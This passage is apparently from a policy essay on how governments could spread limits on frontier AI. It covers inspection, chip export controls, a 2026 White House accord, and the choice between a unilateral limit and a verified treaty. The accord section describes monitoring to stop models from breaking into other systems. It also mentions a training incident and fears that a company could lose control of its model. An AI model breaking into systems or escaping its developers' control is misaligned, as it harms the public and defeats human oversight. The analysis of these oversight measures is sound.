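The EU could make inspection a condition of sale, much as it requires guarantees from Brazil before Brazilian chicken can return to the approved list. This would give the EU influence over companies that want European customers, but little over a military laboratory or a developer that sells nothing in Europe. Open-weight models are also harder to keep out than meat, because Europeans can download them from a developer that has never agreed to the conditions.

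Inspectors would also have difficulty knowing whether they had seen everything. A company could show them one data centre and train a model in another, perhaps on rented computers abroad. Records of where the most advanced chips have gone would help inspectors find such sites.

### Chips as a lever on other countries

AI depends on algorithms, data and computing power. Algorithms and data are easy to copy or steal, as Emery-Xu and colleagues point out, but computing power requires physical chips. Their supply chain has several chokepoints, where a few companies control an essential step. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips.

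A country that controls one of these steps can make its own limit on AI more effective. Developers who want to move abroad will find less computing power there, which reduces leakage. The country can also slow its rivals directly. If the large jurisdiction in the earlier example used chip controls to reduce everyone else's risky development by 25%, the total cut would rise from 45% to 55%.

A small country can have this kind of influence too. The Netherlands does little frontier AI development, so stopping its own developers would hardly affect the rest of the world. Its influence comes from ASML's chipmaking machines. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept the most advanced ones out of China since 2019. Denmark had nothing comparable to withhold from foreign pig farmers.

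Chip controls have serious drawbacks as a way to spread restraint. The United States has used them to stay ahead of China while its own developers continue to build frontier AI, so China has little reason to see them as an invitation to a shared limit. They also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which makes future controls less effective.

Countries that control the supply of chips could instead offer them as a reward to any government that accepts a limit and lets inspectors check it. The treaty that limits the spread of nuclear weapons similarly promises its members help with civilian nuclear energy. But a country that already had enough chips would have less to gain.

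Controlling access to finished models gives a government less influence over AI development abroad. When the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models in June 2026, Froman compared this power to China's control over magnets and Iran's over the Strait of Hormuz. Losing access can hurt a country's businesses, but it does not stop the country's developers from building their own models, and it gives them a strong reason to do so.

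### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as Washington's response to an alarming run of AI safety failures. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

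- The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks them.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

If the companies follow the accord, it could protect people abroad more directly than many foreign laws can. It applies during training, so it covers incidents like the one at Hugging Face, wherever the companies sell their models.

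But the accord does not limit how capable a model may be, and it creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. According to Mascellino, the text says only that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

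Danish pig farmers also gave up most growth promoters voluntarily, but parliament was considering a tax on the drugs, and the government could check sales records afterwards. The accord provides for outside auditors, but a company that ignored them would face no legal penalty. No Chinese developer signed it, so even if every signatory complied, a large part of frontier development would not be covered.

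### Whether to go first

Some advocates want their government to restrict AI at home and then persuade others to follow. The EU already has binding rules and is renewing its push for a global pact, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. EU officials hope the Democrats' victory in both chambers of Congress in November 2026 will make the United States more willing to join. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said working with Congress offered an opportunity but would take time.

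Abiri argues for acting first on national security grounds. He says capabilities spread so quickly that a country which drops its safeguards gives its adversaries tools for information warfare and, later, for making biological weapons. On this view, a limit at home reduces danger from abroad even if no other government copies it. The argument is most convincing for dangers from domestic models that are stolen, copied or openly published, and less convincing for models that rivals could develop without help.

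The main problem with going first is how long others may take to follow. The EU banned most antibiotic growth promoters 13 years after Sweden did, and Swedish farmers could tolerate the wait. A country with a three-month lead in AI could lose it long before other governments finished negotiating.

Others would accept a limit only if rivals accept it too, under a treaty that lets each side check that the other complies. Suppose the large jurisdiction, with 60% of risky development, could reach a deal with a rival that has 30%. If both stopped and nothing leaked to third countries, they would cut the global total by 90%, twice what the large jurisdiction could achieve alone. Offering to stop only if the rival does would therefore reduce development more, on average, than stopping alone if the rival was more than 50% likely to agree. If the talks failed, the large jurisdiction would also have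 given up nothing. But a country that has already stopped can still negotiate, so it could combine the two approaches.

Historical precedent for such a treaty is limited. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case in which major powers held back a powerful weapon when they had no substitute for it. They see the strongest precedent in agreements to stop a technology from spreading, such as those on nuclear weapons. But that kind of agreement would let the countries already at the frontier continue, and much of the danger comes from them.

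A treaty limiting the leading powers themselves would need much more intrusive checks than they have accepted before. Such checks are harder for AI because revealing a model's ability to attack computer systems to inspectors could destroy its military value. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider an international monopoly, in which a single organisation controls the most advanced AI. Monitoring could then be less invasive, but countries would have to give up some sovereignty. They conclude that it is too early to say which approach is most feasible.

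Current proposals vary widely in ambition. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants an international treaty to ban superintelligence, a proposal Froman calls "rather draconian". Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. In September 2026 the country joined 19 others at the United Nations in calling for stronger oversight, while the United States rejected any push to regulate, as The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports.

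Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney raised the subject with Chinese President Xi Jinping in November. They agreed to strengthen cooperation, but the Canadian government's account included no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). On 3 December Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said governments needed to set something up very quickly, as Karadeglija (2026) reports in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*. Even if they do, a board that shares information about incidents would fall far short of a verified limit on development.

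Critics think the United States should reject binding limits altogether. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that authoritarian governments will never feel bound by such treaties and that countries cheat when their security is at stake. They add that countries disagree about what "safe" AI means, and that checking compliance would require access to models, data and code that nobody is likely to grant. They also say that rivals would catch up with or overtake the United States if it slowed down. They still support talking to other countries about safety.

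Their warning about cheating has good precedents, including the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. Such agreements can work, though. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles and let American inspectors verify it. But both sides kept other missiles that could reach many of the same targets, so the case fits Emery-Xu and colleagues' point about substitutes. The objection about access has also weakened somewhat since companies began to admit outside assessors, although admitting a rival government's inspectors would be much harder.

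Much of the disagreement stems from different views of where the danger lies. McBride and Thierer cite research suggesting that AI is unlikely to create new biological or nuclear threats, and they worry most about China gaining the advantage. If they are right, a unilateral limit would give up a great deal for little safety. Someone who fears that an American company could lose control of its own model might share all their doubts about China and still want a limit, because staying ahead of China would not prevent that kind of accident.

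A leading country could also pause as a first step, for no longer than its lead so that it did not fall behind, and offer to extend the pause if its rival joined. A pause that short would do little by itself to reduce the danger, but the country would give up less than by stopping indefinitely and would learn whether its rival was interested. The rival would still need a way to confirm that the work had stopped, and a government that kept foreign inspectors out of its laboratories would have trouble convincing it.
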